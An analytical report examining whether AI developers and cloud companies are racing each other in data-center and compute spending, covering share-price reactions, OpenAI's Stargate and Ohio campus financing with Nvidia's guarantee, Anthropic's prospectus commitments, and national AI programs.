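No published study appears to have tested whether one AI company's spending responds to another's. The data would be thin because the four largest spenders supply only 60 observations over the 15 quarters from the start of 2023 to September 2026, and all four companies hear the same news about AI.

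The closest study is *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), which models the race to release better AI systems. It uses an estimate of how strongly market share responds to a system's capability. A developer that is level with its rivals and has 27% of the market would rise to 46% if it moved 0.3 standard deviations ahead in capability, and would drop to 14% if it fell equally far behind. An even chance of either outcome gives an average share of 30%, more than the 27% from keeping pace. Developers in the model therefore prefer this gamble to keeping pace, and they race to be first.

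Meta's new lab resembles a jump and Apple's use of Gemini resembles falling back, but two companies are too few to test the theory. The study also concerns competition in capability and the timing of releases, not data center budgets. According to the study, older models allow a firm that falls behind to invest either more, to catch up, or less, because its prize has shrunk. Even a good estimate of how firms respond could therefore show an increase or a decrease in investment.

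Share prices are another kind of evidence, because investors should welcome a higher budget if they think the extra spending will be profitable for the firm. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft's stock falls on AI spending concerns* (2025) and *Microsoft beats expectations but its guidance comes up light, disappointing investors* (2026) describe two increases at Microsoft. *微软未上调2026年资本开支指引，盘后拉涨* (李, 2026) covers the July announcement. For October 2026, *Microsoft's cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* (Herrera, 2026) reports the reaction to Meta's results, and Chittum reports the other reactions.

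| Announcement | News about spending | Share price | Other news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, October 2025 | Higher growth than planned | Down almost 4% | Large loss on its OpenAI stake |
| Microsoft, April 2026 | Plan of $190 billion | Little changed | Profit above forecasts |
| Microsoft, July 2026 | No increase; accounting change | Up as much as 10% | Sales and profit above forecasts |
| Meta, October 2026 | Bottom of range raised | Down | Negative free cash flow |
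| Alphabet, October 2026 | Plan unchanged | Down almost 13% | Slower growth in search |
| Microsoft, October 2026 | Plan cut by $5 billion | Up about 4% | Azure growth of 48% |
| Amazon, October 2026 | Plan unchanged | Down about 7% | Sales and profit below forecasts |

Investors seem to prefer restraint in spending, but every announcement came with other news. The two companies whose shares fell most had not changed their 2026 spending plans, so higher guidance can't explain those falls.

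A fall in the share price would not prove that the spending was a mistake either. Wang and Chen describe cloud companies' investment as partly defensive, because a company that doesn't invest may lose customers and partnerships with AI developers. Suppose a new threat reduces a firm's value from $100 billion to $80 billion if it does nothing, or to $90 billion if it builds. If investors learn of the threat and the building plan on the same day, the shares fall by 10% even though building was the better choice. Wang and Chen warn that defensive spending can still destroy value if the new capacity earns too little.

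The rivals' share prices would be more useful for detecting a race. When one company announces a bigger budget, its rivals' shares should rise if investors take it as good news about demand for AI, and fall if they expect the company to take the rivals' customers. Both effects could occur at once and cancel out. The companies also tend to report results close together, which makes it hard to know which company's news moved the shares. Microsoft and Meta reported on the same day in July 2026, as did Microsoft and Alphabet in October.

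## OpenAI and Stargate

At the White House on January 21, 2025, President Trump presented Stargate, a venture that planned to spend $500 billion on AI data centers in the United States within four years. Compute Forecast's *OpenAI's Chris Malone Departs as Data Center Strategy Shifts* lists its initial backers as OpenAI, the Japanese investment company SoftBank, Oracle and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX. They said they would start deploying $100 billion immediately. The next day Elon Musk, who owns a competing AI company, wrote that the backers didn't have the money and that SoftBank had secured well under $10 billion. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that Musk was wrong.

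The size of a project like Stargate is hard to state partly because it can be measured in four ways. The announced size is what the partners say they intend to build. The contracted size is what a supplier has signed to deliver and a customer to pay for. The financed size is what investors and lenders have committed money to, and the operating size is what already runs AI models.

### From $500 billion to $1.4 trillion

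The first site was in Abilene, Texas, where the developer Crusoe was already putting up buildings for a planned 1.2 gigawatts. OpenAI said in July 2025 that it had begun running early workloads there. In September it named five more sites, two in Texas and one each in New Mexico, Ohio and a Midwestern state. By its count these brought the planned total to nearly 7 gigawatts and more than $400 billion. (The name has also gone to a project in the United Arab Emirates.)

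OpenAI's announced commitments then grew much faster than construction. In November 2025 Altman put them at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, for roughly 30 gigawatts. The company's largest cloud contracts came to about $610 billion: a reported $300 billion with Oracle, $250 billion with Microsoft, $38 billion with Amazon and $22 billion with CoreWeave. OpenAI also had agreements with Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom for up to 26 gigawatts of chips, but Nvidia's was a letter of intent that either side could abandon. The chip and data-center deals overlap, since the chips have to be installed in data centers.

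Financing was further behind. Press reports that year described about $71 billion in all: about $15 billion for Abilene, and bank loans of about $38 billion for sites in Texas and Wisconsin and $18 billion for New Mexico. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, later said the company had about 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2025, up from 0.6 in 2024. Most of this capacity was rented and unrelated to Stargate.

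| | Announced | Contracted | Financed | Operating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January 2025 | $500 billion, 10 GW | Part of Abilene | $100 billion promised, amount in hand disputed | About 0.6 GW |
| OpenAI, late 2025 | $1.4 trillion, about 30 GW | About $610 billion of cloud services | About $71 billion reported for four sites | About 1.9 GW |
| Ohio campus, November 2026 | 8 GW | 8 GW, most of a $430 billion backlog | Guarantee of up to $105 billion for 4.25 GW | None |

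### Smaller targets and more renting

OpenAI's projected spending on compute through 2030 fell to roughly $600 billion in February 2026 and later rose to about $750 billion, according to Compute Forecast. Altman's $1.4 trillion total covered eight years. Spread evenly, it comes to $175 billion a year, or $875 billion for 2026 to 2030, so the February cut was about 30% rather than more than half. It was smaller still if he expected spending to rise over the eight years, as he surely did.

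OpenAI had planned to get its computing capacity mainly through Stargate, but it now rents much more from Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and smaller providers, while continuing to develop more than half a dozen sites of its own. *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (Dina, 2026) describes one of the smaller contracts, for 457 megawatts of AMD chips over six years.

OpenAI's spending is hard to see in anyone's capital budget because OpenAI rents equipment. At the New Mexico site, for example, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*. The purchase counts as Oracle's capital spending, and OpenAI pays for it over the years as an operating cost. Adding OpenAI's $750 billion to the budgets of Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle therefore counts much of the same equipment twice.

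It also explains how Nvidia's sales estimate can be consistent with OpenAI's spending plans. Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* estimates that the company could sell roughly $600 billion of equipment for OpenAI's use through 2030. That is four-fifths of what OpenAI expects to spend on compute in the period, which would leave too little for buildings, power and other suppliers' chips. Both figures can be right only if other companies buy much of the equipment and OpenAI is still paying them back well after 2030.

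### What the satellites and permits show

Construction is furthest along in Texas. An image from October 18, 2026 shows work well underway at Stargate Frontier, a campus in Shackelford County that Vantage Data Centers is building for OpenAI. Thomas (2026) reports in the *Cleanview Newsletter* that the state approved 620 gas engines for the site in November, with a capacity of 2,582 megawatts. The previous permit allowed 709 megawatts, less than half of what the campus needs.

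The Ohio campus is by far the largest of OpenAI's projects and the least built. SB Energy, a SoftBank company, is developing it on and around a former uranium enrichment plant in Pike County. In August 2026 OpenAI signed a 20-year lease for 8 gigawatts of computing load, equal to most of the original Stargate target. That load will need about 10 gigawatts of power, including cooling and losses.

*Route 23, Ohio* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the project's filings with satellite images from late October and early November. The images show cleared land near the first two buildings but no foundations. Gas plants with a planned capacity of 9.2 gigawatts are supposed to supply most of the power, but SB Energy describes them in its filing as "not yet financed or constructed". The US and Japanese governments are expected to pay for the plants under a trade deal, but SB Energy has no binding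 or non-binding agreement with any government about this funding. State hearings on a 1.8-gigawatt plant are scheduled for December and January, while a 5-gigawatt plant still had no formal application in mid-November.

The first 800 megawatts should be easier, because they will largely use existing power lines. OpenAI (2026) expects them in 2028 and the whole campus by 2032.

SB Energy is also building two smaller campuses for OpenAI in Texas. Across all three it has contracts for nearly 9 gigawatts, of which about 800 megawatts are under construction and none is operating, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s SB Energy Warrants Are Valued at $5.5 Billion*. Latitude Media reports that the contracts amount to a backlog of $430 billion, while the company's total revenue for the first half of 2026 was $138.7 million. If all the leases run for 20 years, OpenAI will owe SB Energy about $21 billion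 a year at full capacity. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was about $13 billion. That revenue has grown since, and the full rent won't be due until 2032, but the rent doesn't cover the chips.

### Circular financing, step by step

Circular financing means that a supplier invests in, lends to or guarantees a customer that then buys from the supplier. In Ohio it works like this:

1. In January 2026 OpenAI and SoftBank invested $1 billion in SB Energy, which agreed to become a major customer of OpenAI, as OpenAI (2026) announced.
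2. SB Energy gave OpenAI warrants, which are rights to buy its shares at a set price, for becoming the main tenant at one of the Texas campuses. w.media's *SoftBank’s AI infrastructure firm SB Energy files to go public on Nasdaq* puts their value at $5.5 billion in June. SB Energy treats them as a discount on OpenAI's rent.
3. In August, Nvidia paid $1.5 billion for a stake in SB Energy, and it has since agreed to buy another $1.5 billion of shares when the company goes public.
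4. Nvidia guaranteed part of the value of OpenAI's leases in Ohio, up to $105 billion. SB Energy can show this guarantee to lenders, who might not accept OpenAI's promise to pay rent on its own.
5. SB Energy builds the data centers, and OpenAI fills them exclusively with Nvidia's chips. Nvidia expects $150 billion to $200 billion of revenue each time OpenAI equips the first 4.25 gigawatts with a new generation.
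6. OpenAI pays the rent out of its revenue and out of money from its investors, who include SoftBank and Nvidia.

Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, denied that this was circular, writing "No. OpenAI will pay the lease" in a post quoted in Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* (2026). He was wrong by the definition above, since Nvidia is guaranteeing a customer, but his answer does address the cruder charge that Nvidia is buying its own chips. Nvidia's $3 billion of SB Energy shares is at most 2% of the chip sales it expects from one generation at the site, and it pays nothing more unless OpenAI defaults. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026) reports that Nvidia had not yet paid anything under any of its guarantees, which could cost it at most $118 billion.

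Very little of Nvidia's cash therefore circulates through these deals. Nvidia mainly contributes its credit, which is risky because OpenAI is most likely to default if demand for AI disappoints. Nvidia would then have to pay on its guarantees just as its chip sales were falling. The warrants have a similar weakness. SB Energy, OpenAI's landlord, describes itself as "substantially dependent on OpenAI", according to SiliconANGLE, so OpenAI's stake in it would lose value when OpenAI most needed the money.

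### From $250 billion to $105 billion

In late July 2026, press reports said that Nvidia might guarantee as much as $250 billion for the whole 10-gigawatt project. Fortune (2026) reported that Nvidia's shares fell about 4.5% during the day on worries about circular financing. By August 14 the figure was below $120 billion and covered only half the campus. The Next Web's *Nvidia halved its $250bn promise to OpenAI* attributes the change to investors' concern about Nvidia's risk. On August 17 Nvidia signed a guarantee for $105 billion.

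Most of the reduction came from covering less of the site. The first proposal worked out to $25 billion per gigawatt of power. The signed guarantee covers 4.25 gigawatts of computing load, or about 5.3 gigawatts of power, at roughly $20 billion per gigawatt, about a fifth less than first proposed. Nvidia has an option to guarantee the other half of the campus later. If it doesn't, OpenAI has to find another guarantor for that half.

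OpenAI leased all 8 gigawatts, although it had a guarantor for only about half. This looks like eagerness, since a company that wanted to limit its exposure would have leased only that much. However, the lease is less of a commitment than its size suggests, because OpenAI pays only for capacity that SB Energy has finished and can terminate leases if SB Energy misses certain milestones.

### Who loses if OpenAI cannot pay

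The Next Web's *Nvidia is not backing OpenAI's rent. It is backing the buildings* uses Nvidia's securities filing to explain what must happen before Nvidia pays. If OpenAI defaults on a lease or becomes insolvent, SB Energy first has to look for another tenant at the same price. If it can't find one, it has to try to sell. Nvidia pays only what is still missing from a guaranteed minimum value.

For example, a building might cost $10 billion and have a guaranteed value of $8 billion. If a new tenant takes it at the old rent, Nvidia pays nothing. If SB Energy can only sell it for $5 billion, Nvidia pays $3 billion, and SB Energy and its lenders lose the other $2 billion. OpenAI has promised to reimburse Nvidia, but if OpenAI is insolvent, that $3 billion claim may be worth very little.

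Nvidia argues that it could find other tenants because so many companies use its chips. That is plausible if OpenAI fails for its own reasons. For example, a competitor that took its customers would need the space. But the argument is weak if the whole industry has overbuilt, because 8 gigawatts would come onto the market when there was little demand for them.

Other losses would fall outside the guarantee. It applies only to finished buildings, so SB Energy's shareholders and lenders bear the risk during construction. It doesn't cover the chips, and whoever has financed those would be left with equipment that ages quickly. It also ends if OpenAI earns a good enough credit rating. Rooprai and Bautzer reported in *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee* that, at the time of signing, the partners had yet to settle how much of the project's money would be equity and how much debt.

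Pike County would lose too. A term sheet that Pike County (2026) published in November exempts each building from property tax for 15 years. In return, payments would total $1.5 billion if SB Energy built all 17 buildings. Only $120 million of this is due whether or not any building operates. If SB Energy stopped after four buildings, the county and its schools would get about $445 million.

### What an announcement is for

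OpenAI and its partners could sign contracts quietly, and the best-supported explanation for why they announce such large totals so early is that it helps them raise money. OpenAI cannot pay for these projects out of its own income, and Nvidia says that the leading AI developers are growing faster than their balance sheets can support. SB Energy filed to sell shares to the public within weeks of the Ohio announcement, with a backlog that consisted almost entirely of commitments from OpenAI. A company can need outside funding whether or not it is in a race, so this motive alone is not evidence of one.

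The motive of pleasing governments is almost as well documented. Trump launched Stargate, and in February 2026 he unveiled the Ohio campus's $33 billion gas plant, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *OpenAI in Talks to Lease OH Data Center* (2026). The campus needs federal land, permits and public money for its power. In its announcement, OpenAI thanks the Trump administration and discusses American industry at length. The administration may well be racing China, but OpenAI could be describing its plans in terms the administration likes simply because it wants the permits.

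For power and chips, the contract matters more than the announcement because the contract reserves the supply. The Ohio site has power lines with spare capacity because the enrichment plant closed, and only one developer can have them. Signing in 2026 for capacity in 2032 counts as racing under the TIMING test if OpenAI did it because a competitor would otherwise have taken the site, but not if it did it because power plants take years to build. OpenAI's explanation supports both readings. The company says it contracted for its projected long-term needs, but also that the capacity will help "maintain our lead as the frontier AI research laboratory", a goal that requires it to care what its rivals do.

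There is little evidence that OpenAI went beyond wanting a lead and tried to scare rivals off, which would be the purest form of racing. Announcements are poor deterrents because companies can easily change them. A rival who saw the planned figure fall from $1.4 trillion to $600 billion in three months had little reason to give up. No rival gave up in 2025 either. Three days after the White House event, Zuckerberg announced that Meta would spend $60 billion to $65 billion that year, up from $39 billion, though he had probably settled most of that budget beforehand.

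Nvidia has made the clearest attempt to shut out competitors in Ohio. Its guarantee secures a site "to exclusively host NVIDIA AI factories" (Nvidia, 2026) for up to 20 years. OpenAI also buys chips from AMD, and the exclusivity clause keeps AMD out of OpenAI's largest campus. If no other chipmaker could threaten its position, Nvidia might still help a cash-poor customer build, but it would not need the clause. Part of what looks like a race between AI developers may therefore be a race between their suppliers.

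### After the November 2026 elections

On November 3, 2026, Democrats won both houses of Congress after a campaign that supported curbs on data-center construction, and voters approved dozens of local measures against AI infrastructure. Polls collected in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* show that 71% of American adults opposed an AI data center in their area in March, and that the share who thought data centers were mostly bad for the environment rose from 39% in January to 54% in the summer. Just before the vote, *OpenAI wants to rebrand data centers as 'compute campuses'* (Hale, 2026) reported that OpenAI was looking for a friendlier name for data centers.

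Within days, OpenAI was discussing whether to revise its expectations for 2027 capacity, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026). A lower target would mean that OpenAI expects to get fewer permits, not that it wants less capacity.

*OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations* (Deutscher, 2026) summarizes OpenAI's promises to the places where it builds. The company repeated an earlier pledge to pay for all the electricity and grid upgrades its data centers need. It also promised to provide financial assurances so that other customers don't pay for canceled projects, to reduce its power use when the grid is strained, to publish building plans and noise forecasts in advance, and to stop asking local officials to sign broad secrecy agreements. It wants lawmakers to make some of these commitments compulsory for every AI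 company. Such a law would cost OpenAI little, since it has already promised to do these things, and would stop rivals from saving money by promising less. Google and Anthropic have made similar pledges about electricity, so OpenAI's advantage would be small.

Building has continued in the meantime. On November 18, the Pike County commissioners approved the non-binding term sheet with SB Energy, which the parties had finalized at 1:30 that morning (Salley 2026, *Finalized at 1:30 a.m., approved the same day*). Texas also issued the Frontier permit that week. The state's governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, had promised during her campaign to pause all data-center permits until Texas has new safeguards.

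### Slowing every builder at once

Like Microsoft's slowdown in 2025, political limits don't test whether firms are racing. A law that slows every firm reduces spending whether they were racing or not. Rivals' reactions are more informative when one firm chooses to slow down, because the others can still build as much as they like.

The limit's effect on a firm's profit depends on whether its rivals' spending affects its returns. In the four-firm raffle described earlier, a firm that alone cuts its budget from $187.5 billion to $100 billion lowers its expected profit from $62.5 billion to about $51 billion. If a law holds all four to $100 billion, each firm's expected profit rises to $150 billion, because each keeps its one-in-four chance and saves $87.5 billion. A firm whose data centers earn 20% whatever its rivals do would lose $17.5 billion of profit under the same law.

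Racing firms should be more willing to accept a limit that applies to every firm than to slow down alone, and their investors might welcome such a limit. But ordinary competitors would also gain from it, since scarce capacity commands higher prices, so a firm's support for a limit wouldn't show that it is racing. A racing firm may also oppose an actual law because it leaves foreign rivals free to build, or because it freezes the lead of whoever has the most capacity already. OpenAI's proposals don't settle whether it is racing, because they would make builders pay their own costs but would not cap how much they build.

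Limits that affected some companies more than others would be more revealing. If Texas stopped issuing permits, OpenAI would be badly placed because several of its campuses are there. The reaction of companies that build mostly elsewhere would then come close to the RESPONSE test. The test would be imperfect because Amazon also has a large project in Texas, and builders who expect a ban hurry to get their permits first. Texas has already tried a short pause. It approved no gas plants for data centers for about two months in the autumn of 2026, then approved around 5 gigawatts in a single week.

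## Anthropic's purchases of computing capacity

Anthropic develops the Claude AI models and competes directly with OpenAI. Its executives say they decide how much computing capacity to buy by forecasting the company's revenue. A firm that followed only this rule would be responding to an opportunity and would not need to be racing anyone. The prospectus for Anthropic's November 2026 share offering lists what it has promised to pay, so outsiders can check whether its purchases fit the rule.

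### Ordering before the demand is known

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained how the company decides how much computing capacity to buy at a New York Times conference in December 2025. According to Sources' *Anthropic's AI bubble 'YOLO' warning*, he expected annualized revenue of $8 billion to $10 billion by the end of that year and did not know whether 2026 would bring $20 billion or $50 billion. Data centers take one to two years to build, so he already had to decide how much capacity to have in 2027. Buying too little would lose customers to competitors, and buying too much might bankrupt the company. He said Anthropic therefore tries to buy an amount it could pay for even in the "10th percentile" scenario, where only a tenth of outcomes would be worse. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO sees a looming economic risk* quotes him as expecting to be "okay in almost all worlds".

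He gave a more extreme example in February 2026, in Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year. Two more years at that rate would take it from $10 billion to $1 trillion by the end of 2027, and a company certain of that growth could order $1 trillion of computing a year. But if revenue grew only fivefold a year, it would reach $250 billion, a quarter of the bill. Amodei said that even $800 billion of revenue would bankrupt a company that had ordered $1 trillion of computing.

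### One order and two forecasts

An example with invented numbers shows how much of such an order could be due to rivals. Suppose a developer must order next year's capacity now. Capacity costs 50 cents for each $1 of revenue it can support, and unused capacity is worthless. Demand is $20 billion in one forecast and $50 billion in another. The developer orders enough capacity for $35 billion of revenue, which costs $17.5 billion.

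If demand turns out to be $20 billion, the company makes $2.5 billion instead of the $10 billion it would have made with an order of the right size. If demand is $50 billion, it turns away $15 billion of sales and makes $17.5 billion instead of $25 billion. In both cases it makes $7.5 billion less than it would have with the right order.

Suppose demand is equally likely to fall anywhere between the two forecasts. Capacity to serve another dollar of demand costs 50 cents and earns $1 only if demand exceeds what the developer can already serve with its existing order. It is therefore worth adding while the chance of that is above one-half, so the best order serves $35 billion of demand, the midpoint of the forecasts.

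A rival with spare capacity would serve the customers whom the developer turns away, and some of them would never come back. If each dollar of sales turned away also costs the developer 50 cents of later profit, another dollar of capacity is worth $1.50 when demand is high. The developer should then add capacity until the chance of needing more falls to one in three. The best order rises to $40 billion of capacity, which costs $20 billion. Racing accounts for the extra $2.5 billion in cost, an eighth of the new order.

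If $L$ is the later profit lost with each dollar of sales turned away, the best order in billions of dollars of capacity is

$$q = 20 + 30\left(1 - \frac{0.5}{1+L}\right).$$

Even if $L$ is $2, the order rises only to $45 billion, because demand may still be low. If the rival is also short of capacity, customers can't switch to it, and the best order falls back to $35 billion. A cut in the rival's budget would therefore lead this developer to cut its own, which is the kind of racing the RESPONSE test can detect.

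Amodei's rule would not prevent any of this. The 10th-percentile demand in the example is $23 billion. A developer with no savings and no other costs could spend up to that amount, which buys $46 billion of capacity, and still pay its bills if demand were that low. The rule limits how much risk the company takes, and a company could follow it whether it was racing or had no rivals.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) describes Anthropic as planning around the low scenario, which could suggest that it buys only enough capacity to meet demand in that scenario. But in a May 2026 interview, transcribed in Sozai's *Inside Anthropic’s $100 Billion Al Compute Commitment*, finance chief Krishna Rao said he wants the company to "range towards the top end" of the possible outcomes. The two statements are consistent if the low scenario determines how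 much Anthropic can afford and the high one is the demand it would like to serve.

### What Anthropic signed

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would spend more than $100 billion over ten years with Amazon for up to 5 gigawatts of capacity, with nearly 1 gigawatt running by the end of 2026. Anthropic (2026) also announced an agreement with Google and the chip designer Broadcom for several gigawatts of capacity starting in 2027, and called its approach to building capacity "disciplined". CRN's *Broadcom Signs Anthropic, Google TPU ‘Groundbreaking’ Deals To Drive AI Capacity* puts Broadcom's part at about 3.5 gigawatts.

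Anthropic's prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), made the terms public in October. The minimum payments in the table come from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), and the other terms come from *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026).

| Supplier | Commitment ($ billion) | Runs to | Can Anthropic leave early? |
|---|---|---|---|
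| Google | At least 121.3 | 2033 | Only after a serious breach by Google |
| Amazon | At least 110.0 | 2036 | Only after a serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | At least 44.9 | 2033 | Only after a serious breach, or for capacity never delivered |
| SpaceX | Up to 120.5 | 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |

Anthropic owes the first three sums, which total $276.2 billion, whether or not it uses the capacity. Its minimum payments to Google and Amazon each equal about a fifth of the recipient's reported order backlog.

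Anthropic's customers have committed to spend much less with it than it has committed to spend on computing. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that in June Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted sales still to deliver, and that many customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice.

EconoTimes reports that Anthropic's obligations total $900.9 billion, including leases of chips and buildings. Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Some of it may never come due. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) found in *Anthropic, Amended* that $213.8 billion of a slightly earlier total was for arrangements that could still be terminated or that depended on conditions such as a supplier's financing.

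Amodei's 10th-percentile scenario isn't public, but we can test a harsh one in which revenue stops growing. Anthropic took in $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $68 billion a year, and at that rate it would collect about $288 billion by the end of 2030. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts its cash and investments at $131 billion. The total of $419 billion is about $33 billion less than the obligations. Staff pay would widen that gap, while the proceeds of the share offering and any cancelled obligations would narrow it. The company could therefore survive several years of slow growth, though perhaps not a fall in revenue.

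The prospectus is less reassuring than Amodei was. In it, Anthropic warns that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments and says it expects its growth rate to decline. Such warnings tend to be gloomy because lawyers write them to protect a company from lawsuits. These warnings would also be consistent with Amodei's rule if even his low scenario includes rapid growth.

In December 2025, Amodei said a company could overextend itself if it needed to make $200 billion a year by 2027 or 2028. Anthropic's computing obligations average about $117 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030. To keep computing spending at the same share of revenue as in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic would need about $200 billion of revenue a year. That is three times its current revenue, but more than 20 times its revenue when Amodei spoke, so the larger orders are easier to defend now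 by the company's own forecasting method.

Anthropic also kept some freedom to change its plans. Through a program called Anthropic Direct, it leases chips in data centers that its partners set up for it. Cape Fear Advisors quotes the company as saying that it secures the space early but defers the chips "until our specific compute needs are more certain". Like Meta's short lease in Louisiana, this is some evidence against racing at any cost.

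Some of Anthropic's suppliers also fund its growth. Zinner reports that Amazon bought about $5 billion of shares and promised up to $15 billion more, in $5 billion steps as Anthropic reaches computing-capacity milestones. This circular financing gives Anthropic a reason to take capacity sooner that is unrelated to demand or to other AI developers.

### Short of capacity in 2026

Anthropic's revenue grew faster than the range Amodei had given. Revenue was about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $11.6 billion in the second and $17.0 billion in the third. The company ran short of computing capacity, which is consistent with Amodei's account of what happens when a firm orders for a year of slower growth. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* mentions new usage limits that frustrated many customers, though it treats them partly as a sign that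 Anthropic had been underpricing some usage.

The prospectus has better evidence of a race. In the third quarter, Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of computing on short-term contracts. It says this cost "significantly more" than comparable capacity on multi-year terms. Computing costs rose to 58% of revenue, from 48% the quarter before. The company had an operating loss of $567 million, which it attributed mainly to the short-term computing and to $2.0 billion of charges for matching donations.

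Under the TIMING test, paying extra for speed can point to racing. But Anthropic's computing costs rose by about $4.3 billion in the quarter and its revenue by $5.4 billion, so the additional capacity seems to have paid for itself, and a firm without rivals might have bought it too. Such a firm could also have saved money by making customers wait for the long-term capacity due in 2027. Anthropic probably paid some of the premium to keep customers from trying a competitor in the meantime.

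Anthropic signed its agreements with SpaceX between May and October, and expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity. If Elon Musk, SpaceX's owner, had been determined to win Anthropic's customers for his own AI business, he could have kept the chips and let Anthropic turn those customers away.

### Computing for research

Revenue forecasts explain only part of Anthropic's computing purchases. Kahn reports that serving customers cost $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026. Zinner puts total spending on computing and infrastructure at 55% of revenue, or about $9 billion. Kahn gives $9.7 billion for research computing alone, which is more than Zinner's total and probably includes other research costs. On either figure, most of the money went to developing models and other internal uses.

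Rao said there is an amount of computing for model development "that we will not go below", even when this makes it harder to serve customers. He called staying at the frontier the most important thing. His remarks, like those of the chief executives of Alphabet and Meta, suggest that the companies are racing. According to Mowshowitz, the prospectus goes further and claims that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't automate AI research.

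A company would also want better models if it had no rivals, and Rao argued that businesses in particular pay well for them. Amodei told Patel that research has diminishing returns. If a company raised the share of its computing used for research from half to 70%, it could train a model with 1.4 times as much computing, which he thought would improve the model only a little. He expected most developers to use about half their computing for research. But he argued that they can't stop training altogether because they would fall behind and lose their customers, so part of this research is a response to rivals.

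### Growth, and the fear of losing customers

Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about 14 times that of a year earlier. This growth supports common opportunity in one sense, since a company that can't meet demand has a reason to expand whatever its rivals do. It shows a high private return, but the joint return depends on how much of the revenue would otherwise have gone to other AI developers, which Anthropic's accounts can't show. The growth of the cloud companies' sales suggests that most of the revenue was new.

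The third quarter offers some evidence that competitors affect Anthropic's growth. Revenue rose by $5.4 billion, compared with $6.8 billion in the second quarter. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown largely to complaints about Anthropic's recent models and to a strong new model from OpenAI. If he is right, customers switch when a competitor's model improves, so the competitor's research spending affects Anthropic's position. Seasonal patterns or the shortage of computing capacity could also have slowed growth.

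A firm that orders more computing capacity because it fears losing customers to rivals is racing by the definition used here. A baker who makes a few extra loaves for the same reason is too, so how much the fear adds to the order matters more than whether it exists. In the example, this depends on $L$, the later profit lost with each customer. For Anthropic, $L$ may be fairly small, because customers who leave can easily return when it has capacity again. Amodei also expects three or four developers to survive, with models that are good at different things, as in cloud computing.

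Anthropic may also be buying more capacity because it fears being unable to buy any later. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, quotes the prospectus as calling the market for computing "intensely competitive" and warning that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could "prioritize their own compute needs". This fear may lead a company to sign agreements sooner and for longer than its revenue forecast requires, and an agreement that runs to 2036 covers years that nobody can usefully forecast.

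Patel put something close to the RESPONSE test to Amodei. Amodei had asked whether buying $1 trillion of computing a year would bring much more than buying $300 billion, and Patel replied that it would if a competitor was buying a trillion. Amodei conceded "some gain", but said the competitor might go bankrupt first. He added that Anthropic was buying an amount "comparable to what the biggest players in the game are buying". A company that looked only at its own revenue forecast would not need that comparison, though Amodei was also defending himself against criticism that Anthropic was buying too little.

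## National programs in China, Europe, the Gulf and elsewhere

People who call AI development a race often mean a race between countries. *Neglecting the Sustainability of AI is Fuelling a Global AI Arms Race* (Bakhtiarifard, Tözün et al., 2026) gives four examples from a single year: a $52 billion three-year plan by the Chinese company Alibaba, an $11 billion technology fund at a Chinese state bank, an $8 billion national AI fund in China, and €20 billion for AI "gigafactories" in the European Union. But Alibaba expects to earn its money back from customers, and nobody had started building a gigafactory by June 2026. The examples show that many countries want AI data centers, but not why they want them or whether they would want fewer if other countries stopped building.

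### Three motives

A government may want its country to reach advanced AI first. It may want to avoid depending on foreign suppliers, who could raise prices or cut it off. Or it may see data centers and chip plants as a source of jobs, exports and tax revenue, as earlier governments saw steel and cars.

A government that wants to be first is racing by the definition used here, because a rival's progress worsens its position. But a government could also justify the same budget because it wants independence or a new industry, even if every other country stopped spending.

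A government's desire to be first in AI sometimes conflicts with its desire to avoid depending on other countries, which makes the two motives easier to tell apart. Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, measure a country's power in AI mainly by the total computing capacity it can use, and its sovereignty by the share of that capacity it controls itself. Suppose a country can use 100 units of capacity and controls 40 of them, so its sovereignty is 40%. Renting another 100 units from abroad would double its capacity but cut its sovereignty to 20%. A government trying to be first would rent the extra units, while one that mainly feared dependence might refuse.

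A government's other choices also suggest its motives. A government in a hurry would probably give its computing power to a few leading developers and buy the best chips from any willing seller. If it fears dependence on other countries, it would probably be willing to pay more for slower domestic chips. Ordinary industrial policy usually spreads projects across regions, counts the jobs and welcomes foreign customers.

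Clancy and Naugle warn that an arms race might begin if governments start basing decisions on their adversaries' relative power in AI. Their model assumes strategic competition from the start, so it can't show whether this has happened.

### Chinese and American spending

Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* forecasts that capital spending on AI in China will double to 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) in 2026. It estimates American data-center investment at around $800 billion, almost six times as much.

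| 2026 | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| AI and data-center investment | $139 billion | About $800 billion |
| Largest company's budget | ByteDance, $30 billion to $70 billion | Amazon, $220 billion |
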